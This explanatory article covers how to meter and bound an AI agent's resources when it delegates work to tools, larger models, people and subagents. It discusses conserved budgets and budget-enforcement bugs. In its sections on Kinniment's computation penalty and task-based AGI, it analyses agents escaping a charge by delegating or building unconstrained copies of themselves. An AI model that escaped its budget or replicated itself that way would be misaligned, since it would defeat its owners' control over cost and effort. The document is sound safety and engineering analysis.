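# What counts as an AI agent's computation and resources when it acts through tools and people

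## What a budget is for, and five ways to work outside it

An AI agent is a computer system that works toward a goal over many steps, with an AI model choosing each step. Developers and users often give an agent a budget, which is a limit on how much of some resource (text, computing time, money) it may use on a task. A budget is harder to apply than to state, because an agent can get work done elsewhere. It can ask other models questions, start programs that run for hours, pay people, or reuse work that somebody did years ago. Anyone who sets a budget therefore needs an accounting boundary, a rule for which work and resources count against the budget. People disagree about where to draw that boundary, in large part because they want budgets for different reasons.

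### How an agent works and what a meter can count

Most current agents are built on a large language model, a program that reads text and produces more text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe the software that turns such a model into an agent. A harness runs a loop in which the model plans, and the harness translates the model's output into an action and the outcome back into text for the model to read. The loop repeats until the work is done. A scaffold gives the model access to particular tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among these tools.

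Suppose the model writes a command to search a folder of files. The harness passes the command to an ordinary computer, which runs the search and returns a list for the model to read. The agent's own computation, meaning the operations of its own model and program on the hardware assigned to it, is small in this case because the model only writes one line and reads some others. The search itself uses outside resources, meaning computation, labour, stored work or money that serves the task without being part of the agent's own computation.

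The usual unit for a model's work is the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Providers bill by the token, usually at a higher price for text the model writes than for text it reads. A more physical unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a decimal number. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two FLOP per token for each parameter (adjustable number inside it) that it uses, so at equal token counts, a model with 100 billion active parameters does roughly ten times the arithmetic of one with 10 billion. For ordinary programs, the natural unit is processor time, measured in core-hours (one processor core working for one hour). Resource use can also be measured in elapsed time, number of steps, or money.

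*Setting Limits*, a guide to the software that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses to test agents, describes limits on clock time, "working" time, messages, turns (single calls to the model), tokens and dollars. A token limit can cover all tokens, only those the model writes, or a weighted mix such as a tenth of the input plus all the output. Working time is clock time minus waiting, for example for a person's approval. Processes that run in the background during a wait don't count toward working time, so a test can last much longer than its working limit, and UK AISI advises setting a clock limit as well.

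Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, gives a worked example of a token count. An agent has 100,000 tokens to check some software for security problems. It first spends 5,000 tokens on thinking and on a command that runs a checking program. The program's report is 2,800 tokens long, and the model spends another 4,000 on thinking and a second command. It then reads 1,200 tokens of results and writes a 6,000-token report of its own. The total is 19,000, leaving 81,000. The 2,800 tokens are the length of the checking program's report, and the count has no entry for the work of producing it. Had the program run all night on a hundred machines and returned the same text, the agent's total would be the same. (This budget is also advisory. The model reads a running countdown and paces itself by it, and a separate limit on each request does the enforcing.)

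For this reason, *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's internal budget, the tokens its own reasoning generates, from its external budget, the resources its actions commit in the world. In the paper's warehouse simulation, the external budget sets separate limits on dollars, weeks and storage space. This covers far more than a token count does, but only includes resources that somebody has thought to meter.

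### Tasks that end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states more exactly the idea that an AI system should do a bounded job and then stop. His article *Task (AI goal)*, on the explanatory website Arbital, defines a task as a goal that an AI can achieve to the fullest degree while working on only a limited region of space, for a finite time, and with finite effort. Making as many paperclips as possible is not a task under this definition, because more effort always yields more paperclips.

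The less obvious case is the enchanted broomstick of Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice", which Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron and which floods the workshop. Suppose the order comes with a deadline of 1 p.m. and the broomstick maximizes expected utility, where an outcome is worth 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full in time and 0 otherwise. The goal now has a place, a deadline and a highest possible score. It still does not bound effort. The broomstick can never be entirely certain that the cauldron is full, because its cameras or its memory may be faulty, and one more bucket always raises the probability a little. If π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on are plans of growing effort, then

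E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < …

and the maximizer prefers each plan to the one before, up to the greatest effort it can exert.

Arbital suggests a satisficer in its place, an agent that accepts any plan with a high enough expected utility, here at least 0.95. A satisficer can carry out a reasonable plan and do no more, but it could also choose an extreme one. Flooding the workshop meets the threshold, and so does filling the cauldron and wrecking the world after 1 p.m. Ruling out such plans requires further measures, such as a penalty on side effects or mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal only as hard as the task needs.

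Arbital's *Limited AGI* argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level, may need only limited material and cognitive powers if its tasks are limited in scope. Its designers could then avoid running a dangerous search at all, which is safer than running it and hoping that it returns the right answer. The article describes two obstacles. More power helps with almost any goal, so designers would have to counter the incentive to acquire it throughout the system. A general system also has no separate module for each subject that they could limit.

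*Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the example of an AI told to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The AI should not seek more resources than the painting needs, and it should ask before taking on new ones. It should not build a second AI that paints the cars and then carries on painting. If its operators abort the job, any machines it has started must stop too. These requirements cover much more than the system's own computation. In Disney's *Fantasia*, the broomstick makes more broomsticks after Mickey tries to destroy it, and they keep pouring water, so a limit on the buckets it carried itself would not have reduced the flooding.

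### Four reasons to set a budget

The most ordinary reason to set a budget is cost. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software-repair problems, four times per problem. For the same model and problem, the most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times the tokens of another. The most expensive runs did not succeed more often. The models also predicted their own token use poorly (the correlation with actual use was at most 0.39) and systematically guessed too low. An owner who wants a predictable bill therefore needs a cap.

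For this purpose, an agent's resources should include everything its work is billed for, and existing tools differ in how much of that they count. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide to Anthropic's hosted agents, describes a dollar cap that counts the token cost of the agent and of any subagents, which are systems the agent starts and gives a goal. The platform checks the total between requests to the model, so a demonstration with a cap of $0.10 stopped at $0.12. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) describes a method that is stricter about overshooting. It reserves the highest possible price of each request in advance and refuses any request that the balance could not cover. However, it counts only model tokens and leaves out charges for hosted tools such as web search. Docker, whose software also runs agents under spending caps, notes that its budget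 enforcement does not cover work passed to an external harness.

A budget can also make comparisons fair. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the allowance from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software-engineering tests by about 25%. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could complete cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes with an 80% success rate. With 50 million, it reached the same success rate on tasks that take about four hours. A score therefore means little unless the budget is reported and covers the same things for every system. An agent that uses 1 million tokens of its own and 9 million of another model's should not be listed with 1-million-token results. The institute's own concern is instead that low caps make models look weaker than they are, especially newer ones.

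A third use of a budget is to limit what a system can do. One of AISI's simulated networks for hacking tests would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model the institute tried completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A lower cap would have prevented those models from completing it. The institute does not propose caps as a safeguard, and they would be an unreliable one. Newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens, so a cap that works this year may not work next year. A cap also works only if it counts all the computation the agent can get, because an agent can use a stronger model to do what it could not do itself.

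Lastly, a budget can keep effort bounded. In the broomstick example, the endless series of plans ends if the broomstick may carry only ten buckets. *The advantage of not being open-ended*, a forum post on designing safe AI, recommends a finite allowance like this, together with completion criteria that the computer can always check. For this purpose, the budget should count everything the agent starts, including things that cost its owner nothing and things that continue after the agent has stopped.

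A boundary may serve one of these purposes well and fail another. The cap Avilla describes works well for holding down a model bill. But it is a weak bound on effort, because a program that the agent leaves running overnight adds only the tokens needed to start it and read its output. Ready-made solutions from earlier work can spoil a comparison between two agents if only one has them, but an owner who cares only about this month's spending has no reason to count them.

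### The timetable

An invented example shows how poorly a token meter can measure the work behind a result. A school gives an agent 100,000 tokens and $5 and asks it for next year's timetable, in which no teacher, class or room may be double-booked. The meter counts the text the agent's model writes and the new text it reads. The agent can get help in five ways.

| What the agent does | What its own token meter records | What the meter leaves out |
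|---|---|---|
| (1) Asks a larger model | 2,000 tokens | 400,000 tokens spent by the larger model |
| (2) Starts a solver, a program that searches for a schedule meeting all the rules | 500 tokens | Six hours on 64 processor cores, or 384 core-hours |
| (3) Pays a person $4 to do the work | Only the text of the request and the reply | The person's labour, and the $4 |
| (4) Fetches last year's timetable | Only the text of the file as the agent reads it | All the work that went into last year's timetable |
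| (5) Publishes a draft and lets teachers' swaps repair it | Only the text of the draft and its posting | Every swap, including those made after the agent has stopped |

The larger model uses four times as many tokens as the agent's whole allowance, and 200 times as many as the meter shows for the request. If it also has ten times as many active parameters, the gap in FLOP is about 2,000-fold. We can't calculate a similar ratio for the solver because core-hours do not convert into tokens. Asking the model and starting the solver would together use 2.5% of the agent's token allowance.

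The $5 budget covers some of the resources that the token count leaves out, but how much it covers depends on who pays. At $10 per million tokens, the larger model's work would cost $4, which is within the budget, but if the school has a flat subscription, the agent would spend nothing. Renting the cores at, say, 4 cents an hour each would cost about $15 and exceed the budget, while the same run on a machine the school already owns would cost the agent nothing. The $4 for the person counts against the budget but gives little idea of how much work was done, since the same sum might buy ten minutes of one person's time or two hours of another's. Neither measure includes the weeks that a deputy head may have put into last year's timetable. Neither includes the teachers' swaps, which improve the timetable although the agent has not asked anyone in particular for help and each teacher trades lessons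 for their own reasons.

The school could set the agent's budget in four ways. The narrowest is to count only the agent's own computation, so that asking the larger model uses 2,000 tokens and starting the solver uses 500. The school could also count any part of the task that the agent delegates to another model, program or person. It could go further and count everything that went into the result, including work that people finished before the agent began. Or it could leave the inputs uncounted and limit the agent's effects, meaning what it changes in the school and beyond.

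## Counting only the agent's own computation

If the school counts only the agent's own computation, it excludes the larger model's 400,000 tokens and the solver's 384 core-hours, which are either counted as someone else's or not counted at all. For some purposes this exclusion is a loophole, but the rule has advantages that wider boundaries lack.

### The case for a narrow boundary

An agent's own computation leaves an exact record. Everything a language model reads and writes passes through software that splits the text into tokens and can count them, so two people who apply the same method to the same transcript get the same number. No comparable record exists for the work behind a web page or the effort of a person who answers an email.

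Whoever owns the machine can also enforce the limit without anyone's help. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models divide one budget among six problems. In the half of the test without tools, the researchers pass the budget to the model's provider as a maximum output length, and the output stops there even if the model has not finished. A limit that covered a contractor's hours or another company's servers would depend on reports from the contractor or the company, which might be late or wrong.

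The narrow rule can be applied without judging who caused what. Suppose a teacher sees the agent's draft timetable, swaps two lessons and mentions it to a colleague, who then rearranges the whole of Friday. With a wider boundary, we would have to decide whether the agent caused the changes to Friday. The narrow rule excludes both teachers' work regardless, because neither teacher is part of the agent's program.

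This method also counts each piece of work once. If the larger model has its own budget, that budget already includes its 400,000 tokens, and counting them towards the agent as well would count them twice in the school's total. An organisation that metered every system separately could add up the readings. Metering every system is a demanding condition, though, since the total would leave out a solver running on an unmetered machine.

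A running count of the agent's own use is helpful even when it is incomplete. Lin and colleagues replayed recorded runs to the models that had produced them. At each step, the researchers reported the resources used so far and asked how much more the task would need, or whether it had become impossible. Ending every run at the first answer of "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

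However, counting tokens exactly doesn't always make a comparison between models fair. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) gave seven models 60 chip-design tasks, first with at most 4,096 output tokens per answer and later with 16,384. Under the lower cap, GPT-5 returned no usable answer on 22 tasks. Under the higher cap, it returned one on every task, its passes rose from 28 to 43, and it moved from fifth place to first. Other conditions also changed between the two rounds, so the cap may not explain the whole difference. Wang and colleagues instead measure how many tokens each model uses without a budget, then allow it 20% or 80% of that amount. In the abstract-reasoning contests with the tighter budget, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 15,500 tokens and GPT-5.5, which ran with its thinking mode off, got only 36. A uniform cap would have limited the two models to very different degrees.

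### Counting commands, tokens and calls

In the other half of their test, Wang and colleagues give the models a command line and count actions instead of tokens. A command uses one unit if it computes anything, for example by running a Python program, a compiler, a solver or a text-processing tool such as grep or sort. It uses one unit however much computing it does, even if it fails or times out. The agent can read a file, note which problem it is working on, write out a program and record an answer without using any units. Once the units run out, the software blocks further computing commands but still lets the agent write down answers it already has.

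This method counts the agent's decisions to start a computation and applies the same charge to each. It doesn't count the model's own operations, since compilers and solvers run outside the model. The software can classify a command before running it, without predicting how long it will take. However, the charge doesn't depend on the size of the job, so it is the same for a command that adds two numbers as for one that tries ten million timetables. The test machine has its own resource limits, but they don't change the charge. An agent can therefore write a long program without charge and run it in one command, for a tenth of the charge for doing the same work in ten commands.

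The action budget also leaves out the model's own tokens, so an agent can reason at length in its messages before using any of the budget. This may be why the budget matters much more in some subjects than in others. With one unit for six mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 4.46 on average, and with six units it solved 4.85. In competitive programming, it produced 2.24 correct solutions with four units and 4.52 with sixteen. A model can do a good deal of mathematics in its own text, but it uses up budget every time it compiles or tests a program.

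Lin and colleagues draw their line between the model and the world. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the new tokens at each turn, the internal cost after k turns is

C_k = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k

and a run of T turns is within an internal budget B if C_T ≤ B. External costs add up in the same way, but separately for each resource. This avoids having to invent an exchange rate between tokens and storage space. An agent that has overfilled the warehouse can't make up for it by thinking less.

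The agent's own computation is harder to separate out when it uses tools. In one of the paper's tasks, the agent sends queries to a search server and reads the replies. As with the checking program in Anthropic's example, only the length of each reply counts toward the agent's computation. The paper lists tool calls under both internal and external costs. That is reasonable for a call that uses tokens and also commits outside resources, but the designer must still decide how much a call to another model should count beyond its text. If the designer sets no external limit on such calls, they count for almost nothing. The experiments can't show whether agents would take advantage of this, because they tested how well agents estimate costs and set no budget constraint.

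An agent can exceed even a limit that covers only its own tokens if the software doesn't check the total during a call to the model. In a second set of tasks, Bhadra had agents repair existing chip designs under limits on tokens, seconds and tool calls. The software compared the totals with the limits before each call to the model and after each tool finished. It did not interrupt a call under way, so one long call could run past the limit. Of 56 runs, 31 exceeded their token limit, by as much as 24,652 tokens.

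Bhadra traced the token overruns to two faults. Before each call, the software let the model use its whole remaining budget for the reply and reserved nothing for the input. If 10,000 tokens remained and the model had to read 12,000 tokens of history, a 10,000-token reply would put it 12,000 over budget. The software also skipped the budget check after a call in which the agent declared itself done, so one run with a limit of 150,000 tokens ended at 155,657 with no overrun recorded. Bhadra has since fixed both faults, in part by reserving tokens for input before each call, much as OpenAI's spending controller reserves the highest possible price. The owner of a machine can therefore enforce a narrow budget exactly, but only with software that reserves in advance or cuts the model off mid-reply.

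The limits on seconds and calls make up for some of what a token count leaves out. While a tool analyses the timing of a chip design, the agent uses no tokens, but the clock runs and the number of calls rises by one. A limit on elapsed time is a simple way to count work the agent has to wait for, although it counts an hour on one machine the same as an hour on a hundred. Bhadra's agents also had very little to delegate to, since they could only read files, overwrite the design, run three checking tools and declare themselves done. Counting only the agent's own computation leaves out little that matters in a closed setting like this, but far more when the agent has an open command line or the internet. Theorists have proved that even a very small computation can make use of a much larger one.

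### Why a crude charge might protect itself

All these rules give an agent a reason to move work elsewhere, where it counts for less or nothing. Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, argues that the agent might fail to do so even if the rule is crude, because looking for a way to do it also takes computation. The argument concerns a penalty rather than a cap, with each bit of computation that the agent uses in choosing a plan lowering its utility a little. Such a penalty makes sense only for an embedded agent, one whose thinking is a physical process inside the world it acts on, since only then can its goal refer to that process. One simple version that already exists is Alex Graves's adaptive computation time, which lets a neural network decide at each step whether to go on computing and penalises it during training for the time it takes.

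Kinniment accepts that no designer will specify the penalty for computation perfectly, and that some of the agent's best plans will avoid it, for example by handing the computation to another machine. But an agent penalized for every plan it considers has reason to take an early one that is good enough. If most of the good-enough plans don't avoid the penalty, the agent will probably choose one of them. Even an imperfect penalty would then make the agent less likely to avoid it.

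A small model gives the exact effect on search. The agent draws plans one at a time. Each draw reveals the plan's value, a random number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. The agent can stop at any point and carry out the best plan it has drawn, whose value is u. Its utility is u minus c for each draw.

To decide whether to draw again, the agent compares the cost with the expected gain. The next plan beats the current best with probability 1 − u. If it does, its value is equally likely to lie anywhere between u and 1, so the average improvement is (1 − u)/2. The expected gain from one more draw is therefore

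(1 − u) × (1 − u)/2 = (1 − u)²/2

and the agent does best to stop once c is larger than this, which means once

u > 1 − √(2c)

Deciding whether to draw again only requires looking one draw ahead. The best value so far never falls, so the expected gain from another draw never rises. If one more draw isn't worth making now, no later one will be.

With c = 0.005, the square root of 2c is 0.1, and the agent stops once it has a plan worth more than 0.9. With c = 0.08, the square root is 0.4, and it stops above 0.6. If c is 0, it keeps drawing until it finds a perfect plan. If c is more than 0.5, it never starts, because the average plan is worth only 0.5.

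Like the broomstick that kept fetching water, this agent maximizes expected utility, but it behaves like a satisficer because searching further would lose more utility than it is likely to gain. Kinniment suggests that this mildness might be stable because it comes from that tradeoff rather than from a separate rule to settle for less, which the agent could remove.

The model also gives a rough idea of how much protection a charge offers. Suppose one plan in a hundred is an escape, meaning a delegation that gets around the charge. The agent doesn't know in advance that escapes exist, but would accept any it drew. If it accepts other plans only above a threshold t, the chance that the first plan it accepts is an escape is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − t)).

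| Cost per draw | Agent stops above | Average number of draws (no escapes) | Average spent on draws (no escapes) | Chance that the accepted plan is an escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.005 | 50% |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.05 | 9% |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.5% |

A higher charge makes an escape less likely here, but it also lowers the average value of an accepted plan, from 0.95 at the middle charge to 0.8 at the highest.

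However, the protection depends heavily on the agent's ignorance, because a charge on thinking discourages a search only if the agent expects to gain less from the search than it would be charged. Suppose the agent knows that one plan in a hundred would free it from the charge for its next 25 decisions. With a charge of 0.08 per draw, each decision brings it 0.6 on average (a plan worth 0.8, less 0.2 for the draws), compared with nearly 1 without the charge. The escape is therefore worth about 25 × 0.4 = 10. Even if the agent already has a perfect ordinary plan, worth 1, the expected gain from another draw is about 0.01 × (10 − 1) = 0.09. This is more than the 0.08 charge, so the agent keeps drawing until it finds the escape.

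### What happens after one escape

Kinniment describes the post's arguments as rough and exploratory, and doesn't expect a straightforward version to produce stable mildness in real agents. One difficulty is that the charge in the model is perfectly specified and covers only the computation used to choose a plan. A real meter would probably also count the computation needed to carry the plan out. The agent would then favour plans that need little computation to carry out as well as plans that are quick to find, so raising the charge to make it search less would also change what it does. In the timetable example, a high charge might lead the agent to copy last year's timetable with its faults because checking for clashes takes computation.

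A well-specified charge could have the useful side effect of giving the agent a reason to stop. When the charge for further computation exceeds the benefit it could bring, the agent does best by using as little as possible, which might include switching itself off. In Kinniment's example, an agent given a series of increasingly hard puzzles solves and checks what it can, then stops. But if the puzzles are too hard or the charge is too high, the same reasoning leads the agent to give up at the start.

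The most serious weakness is that the protection and the charge depend on each other. If the agent once succeeds in delegating its thinking to a place where the charge doesn't apply, it no longer has a reason to search less, and from the next step it is a full maximizer again. The chances of this add up over a long task. If the agent escapes with probability p at each step, the probability that it escapes at least once in n steps is

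1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of escape is 1% per step, the chance of at least one escape in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping that total below 5% would require a chance of no more than about 1 in 2,000 per step. Kinniment concludes that the designer would need a very low chance of escape per step, a limited number of steps, or an additional technique to keep the mildness in place.

Even a partial escape can do damage, because an agent that reduces the charge on some of its thinking will search longer at the next step, which makes it more likely to find a better way out. In the table, an agent that cuts its charge per draw from 0.08 to 0.005 raises its chance of accepting an escape from 2.5% to 9%. Kinniment warns that this feedback could cause sudden shifts from mild to extreme behaviour that are hard to anticipate, for instance when a designer adjusts the charge or when the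 agent's view of the possible rewards changes.

A commenter on the post raised a simpler problem. An agent's goal of thinking efficiently applies only to its own thinking. If the agent works out how to build a copy of itself without this constraint, its goal doesn't discourage this, and the copy can think without restriction on the original's behalf. The commenter considered extending the goal to every agent that the first one creates or helps to create, and thought this would be hard and might make the agent less capable, but was perhaps feasible.

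Kinniment replied that such a measure would be very difficult or impossible to specify well, partly because it would have to cover the thinking of successors without covering all future human thinking. Kinniment hoped only that a crude penalty would make the agent less likely to choose the copy. This is least likely to work for agents whose software already includes a command for starting subagents, because they don't have to search for the idea.

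## Charging the agent for what it delegates

A budget that covers only an agent's own tokens does little to limit an agent that can start subagents with one command. The obvious fix is to charge any work the agent delegates to another model or program to the agent's own allowance. In the timetable example, the larger model's 400,000 tokens would then exceed the agent's allowance of 100,000, so the agent could not make the request. The school would have to raise the allowance, or the larger model would have to do the work with fewer tokens.

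### One account for the whole job

Designers of operating systems faced the same problem in the 1990s. Banga, Druschel and Mogul (1999), in *Resource Containers*, studied web servers, the programs that answer requests for web pages. Operating systems of the time tracked resource use by process, or running program. This works when one program does one job, but a web server may handle thousands of connections inside a single process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, also does much of the work for each connection, and most systems charged that work to whichever process happened to be running, or to none.

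The server started helper processes to generate pages on demand. The operating system gave each helper its own share of the processor, so the server could get more of the machine by starting more helpers. In one experiment, each helper needed about two seconds of processor time. With four running at once, the main server process got only 40% of the processor and delivered ordinary pages at 44% of its maximum rate.

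The remedy was a resource container, an account that belongs to an activity, such as answering one request, instead of to a program. When the server passes a request to a helper, it passes the container along, and the kernel charges the helper's work to the same account. Containers can be nested, and a parent's limits constrain its children, so an administrator can cap the total processor time of all helper requests without knowing how many helpers there will be. The bookkeeping added little time, since creating a container took 2.36 microseconds and answering a request for a small file took 338.

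Banga and colleagues separated two questions that the operating-system process had tied together: what a program is allowed to access, and whose account its work is charged to. The same separation is useful for agents, since a larger model that an agent consults is a different program, probably running on a different machine, but this doesn't settle whose budget it should use. The analogy is weaker when it comes to measurement, because a kernel can track all the work on its own machine, while an agent's harness can track only what passes through it.

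### Dividing an allowance instead of copying it

Suppose an agent with 100,000 tokens starts three subagents, each of these starts three more, and so on to four levels below the first agent. If every new agent gets a copy of the original allowance, there are

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121

agents, which together hold 12.1 million tokens. No agent has to break its own limit for the group to spend 121 times what the owner intended.

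A conserved budget prevents this because the agent divides it when it delegates. The usual statement of the rule is that the children's budgets sum to no more than the parent's. This is not quite enough if the parent also goes on spending its full allowance, since each of the five levels could then use 100,000 tokens, or 500,000 in all. The parent has to give up what it hands over. If it starts with B, keeps b₀ for its own work and gives its k children b₁ to b_k, the rule is

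b₀ + b₁ + … + b_k ≤ B

This limits the total for the whole tree to 100,000, whatever the tree's shape. The lowest subagents and their parent together use no more than the allowance the parent received, so we can treat them as one agent with that allowance. Repeating this step one level higher each time eventually leaves only the first agent, with its allowance of 100,000.

If each agent keeps a quarter of what it receives and gives a quarter to each of its three children, the rounded allowances are as follows.

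| Level | Agents | Tokens each agent receives | Tokens the whole level spends itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1 | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 25,000 | 18,750 |
| 2 | 9 | 6,250 | 14,063 |
| 3 | 27 | 1,563 | 10,547 |
| 4 | 81 | 391 | 31,641 |

An allowance of 391 tokens is barely enough to read a set of instructions, so a conserved budget also discourages long chains of delegation. If Disney's broomstick had started with ten buckets to share among all its copies, the copies could have carried only ten buckets in total.

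However, conserving the total number of tokens does not conserve computation. If an agent gives 50,000 tokens to a model with ten times as many active parameters, that model does roughly ten times the arithmetic the agent could have done itself with those tokens. An owner who wants to limit computation has to charge the larger model's tokens at a higher rate, in this case ten tokens from the agent's budget for each token the larger model uses.

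### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, build this rule into a general form of agreement between an agent and whoever gives it work. They write a contract as

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

where I describes the input, O the required output and its minimum quality, and S the tools and other skills the agent may use. R is a list of resource limits, for example 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5. T sets the starting time and the duration. Φ gives the conditions for success, and Ψ the conditions that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded. Exceeding any one resource limit is such a condition.

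An agent with a contract can write subcontracts for other agents, as long as the subcontracts' resource limits add up to no more than its own. All eight agent frameworks that Ye and Tan compared can cap the number of rounds and the running time, but none had such a conservation rule for delegation.

The agent in charge can divide the budget equally, in proportion to each part's expected difficulty, or in response to requests. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10 to 15% as a reserve. Unspent tokens return to a common pool. Suppose the school's agent keeps a reserve of 10,000 tokens and gives three subagents 30,000 each. If the first finishes after using 18,000, its 12,000 unspent tokens bring the pool to 22,000, which the agent can pass to a subagent that needs more.

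Somebody still has to split the budget before knowing how much each part of the task will need. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) reports an experiment by Hamri and Talgam-Cohen that compared two ways of doing this. In one, a model divided the budget directly. In the other, the model only estimated the quality each part would reach at each level of spending, and an ordinary optimisation algorithm then divided the budget. The second method preserved more of the quality that an unlimited budget would have given, and its advantage grew as the budget got tighter.

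Ye and Tan tested conservation on 50 research topics. For each, a coordinating program divided at most 100,000 tokens among three agents, which gathered material, analysed it and wrote a report. None of the 50 trials violated the allocation rule. The software checked the rule whenever it handed out a budget, so the result shows that the check worked but provides little evidence of how the agents would have behaved without it.

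In one trial, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time Ye and Tan's software stopped it. The software, like Bhadra's, checks the total only between calls, so a call can take the agent over its limit before the software can refuse the next one. The allocation rule still held, because it concerns the limits given to agents, not how much they use.

The possible overshoot grows with the number of agents. If one call can use up to m tokens, an agent just below its limit can finish almost m tokens above it. For n agents whose limits sum to B, total use can therefore approach

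B + n × m

With three agents and calls of up to 16,000 tokens, a budget of 100,000 tokens could result in 148,000 being used. With the 121 agents of the earlier tree and calls of up to 5,000 tokens, the total could reach 705,000, even though the budget was divided correctly at every step. OpenAI's spending controller prevents this by reserving the most tokens a call could use before the call starts, so an agent with 391 tokens left can't start a 5,000-token call.

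### The $47,000 loop

Ye and Tan open their paper with a story from late 2025. Two of the four agents in a research system spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, and the team found out only when it got a $47,000 bill. The paper cites an article by Teja Kusireddy on the news site Tech Startups. Anhaia writes in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* that the story first appeared on the blogging site Medium.

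The account comes from a company called GetOnStack, and its weekly costs don't add up to the reported $47,000. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) lists them as $127 in the first week, $891 in the second, $6,240 in the third and $18,400 in the fourth, a total of $25,658. okodi's *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working* attributes the remaining $21,342 to infrastructure and computing costs that the original report did not itemise, but Anhaia describes the whole $47,000 as spending on model calls. ZenML also warns that the account promotes GetOnStack's own product, a platform with built-in spending limits. I would not rely on the exact total.

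This kind of failure is much better documented. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 confirmed cases in which agents in real use overran their budgets, and 28 design gaps that the maintainers of agent software have acknowledged.

A conserved budget would end a loop like this one. Each request for clarification would transfer part of the sender's remaining token allowance to the receiver, so the two agents would eventually run out of tokens. If each request gave the receiver a fresh allowance instead, the agents could continue forever without exceeding their limits.

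Ye and Tan tested a smaller loop, in which one agent wrote code and another reviewed it and could send it back. On 70 programming problems, pairs with a contract used 3,461 tokens on average and pairs without one used 34,606. The pairs with contracts solved 52.9% of the problems and the others 60.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The token limit probably explains little of the reduction in tokens, because it was 50,000, about 14 times what the average pair with a contract used. Those pairs also had at most three rounds instead of six and could read how much of their budget remained.

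### Mistakes in the bookkeeping

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that divides an agent's budget whenever it hands work to another agent. The library subtracts the child agent's allowance from the parent's, so they can't both use it. If the parent has a limit on some resource, the child must have one too. Otherwise an agent with 1,000 tokens left could start a child with no limit.

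An early version of Concordat, 0.0.3, had an instructive fault, which was that it accepted negative amounts. Suppose a parent with 100,000 tokens gives a child −50,000. The software subtracts the child's share from the parent's, and the parent now has

100,000 − (−50,000) = 150,000

The two allowances still add up to 100,000, but the parent can spend 150,000. The conservation rule prevents this only if every share is zero or more, which version 0.0.4 requires. That version also fixed a second fault, which had let agents continue after their dollar budget ran out.

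Concordat limits each reply from the model to the tokens that remain in the budget. If the budget also covers the text the model reads, this limit could have the same fault Bhadra found in the chip-design tests, where the software reserved no tokens for the input. Sikaroudi's experiments don't settle this because they test a different feature of the library, whether agents wait for a customer's explicit "yes" before changing a booking.

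*Token Budgets* takes a stricter approach, using the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, to catch such mistakes before the agent starts. It defines a budget in the programming language Rust as a value that a program can split, merge and spend but never copy. If a programmer writes code that spends an allowance after handing it to a subagent, the code doesn't compile. This only helps with new agents written in Rust, and most agent frameworks use Python. A compiler also can't check what happens once a request has left the program.

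### Lost replies and split networks

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, ask what happens to a conserved budget when agents run on several machines and messages go missing. In their opening example, a coordinator splits a budget of two payments equally between workers A and B.

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
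3. After a while the coordinator concludes that A has failed and returns A's unit to the pool.
4. B receives the returned unit and makes another payment.
5. A's original payment, which was only slow, goes through.

The workers have now made three payments but had permission for only two. The recorded shares added up correctly at each step. The mistake was treating a missing reply as proof that nothing had happened.

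Zhu and Wang's answer is to keep uncertain work on the books. Each unit of budget is always in exactly one of six states, and the states add up to the amount first issued:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

A unit is in transit while it moves between agents, and reserved once an agent has earmarked it for a particular action. It goes into quarantine when the agent sends the request, and becomes committed when a trustworthy confirmation arrives. If there is proof that the action did not happen, the unit becomes available again. If nobody can ever find out whether the action happened, the system may write the unit off as forfeited but may not spend it again. In the example, A's unit would stay in quarantine after the lost reply, and B would have nothing left to spend.

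The same bookkeeping handles several other faults. Every action has a fixed identifier, so the gateway (the checkpoint through which all outside actions pass) can detect a repeated request. An agent saves its reservation to permanent storage before it sends anything, so a process restarted after a crash can look up what had already begun. If two subagents pass their results to one reviewer, each with a reference to the same 10,000 unspent tokens, a program that counted both references would credit the reviewer with 20,000. Zhu and Wang avoid this by tracking where each unit came from.

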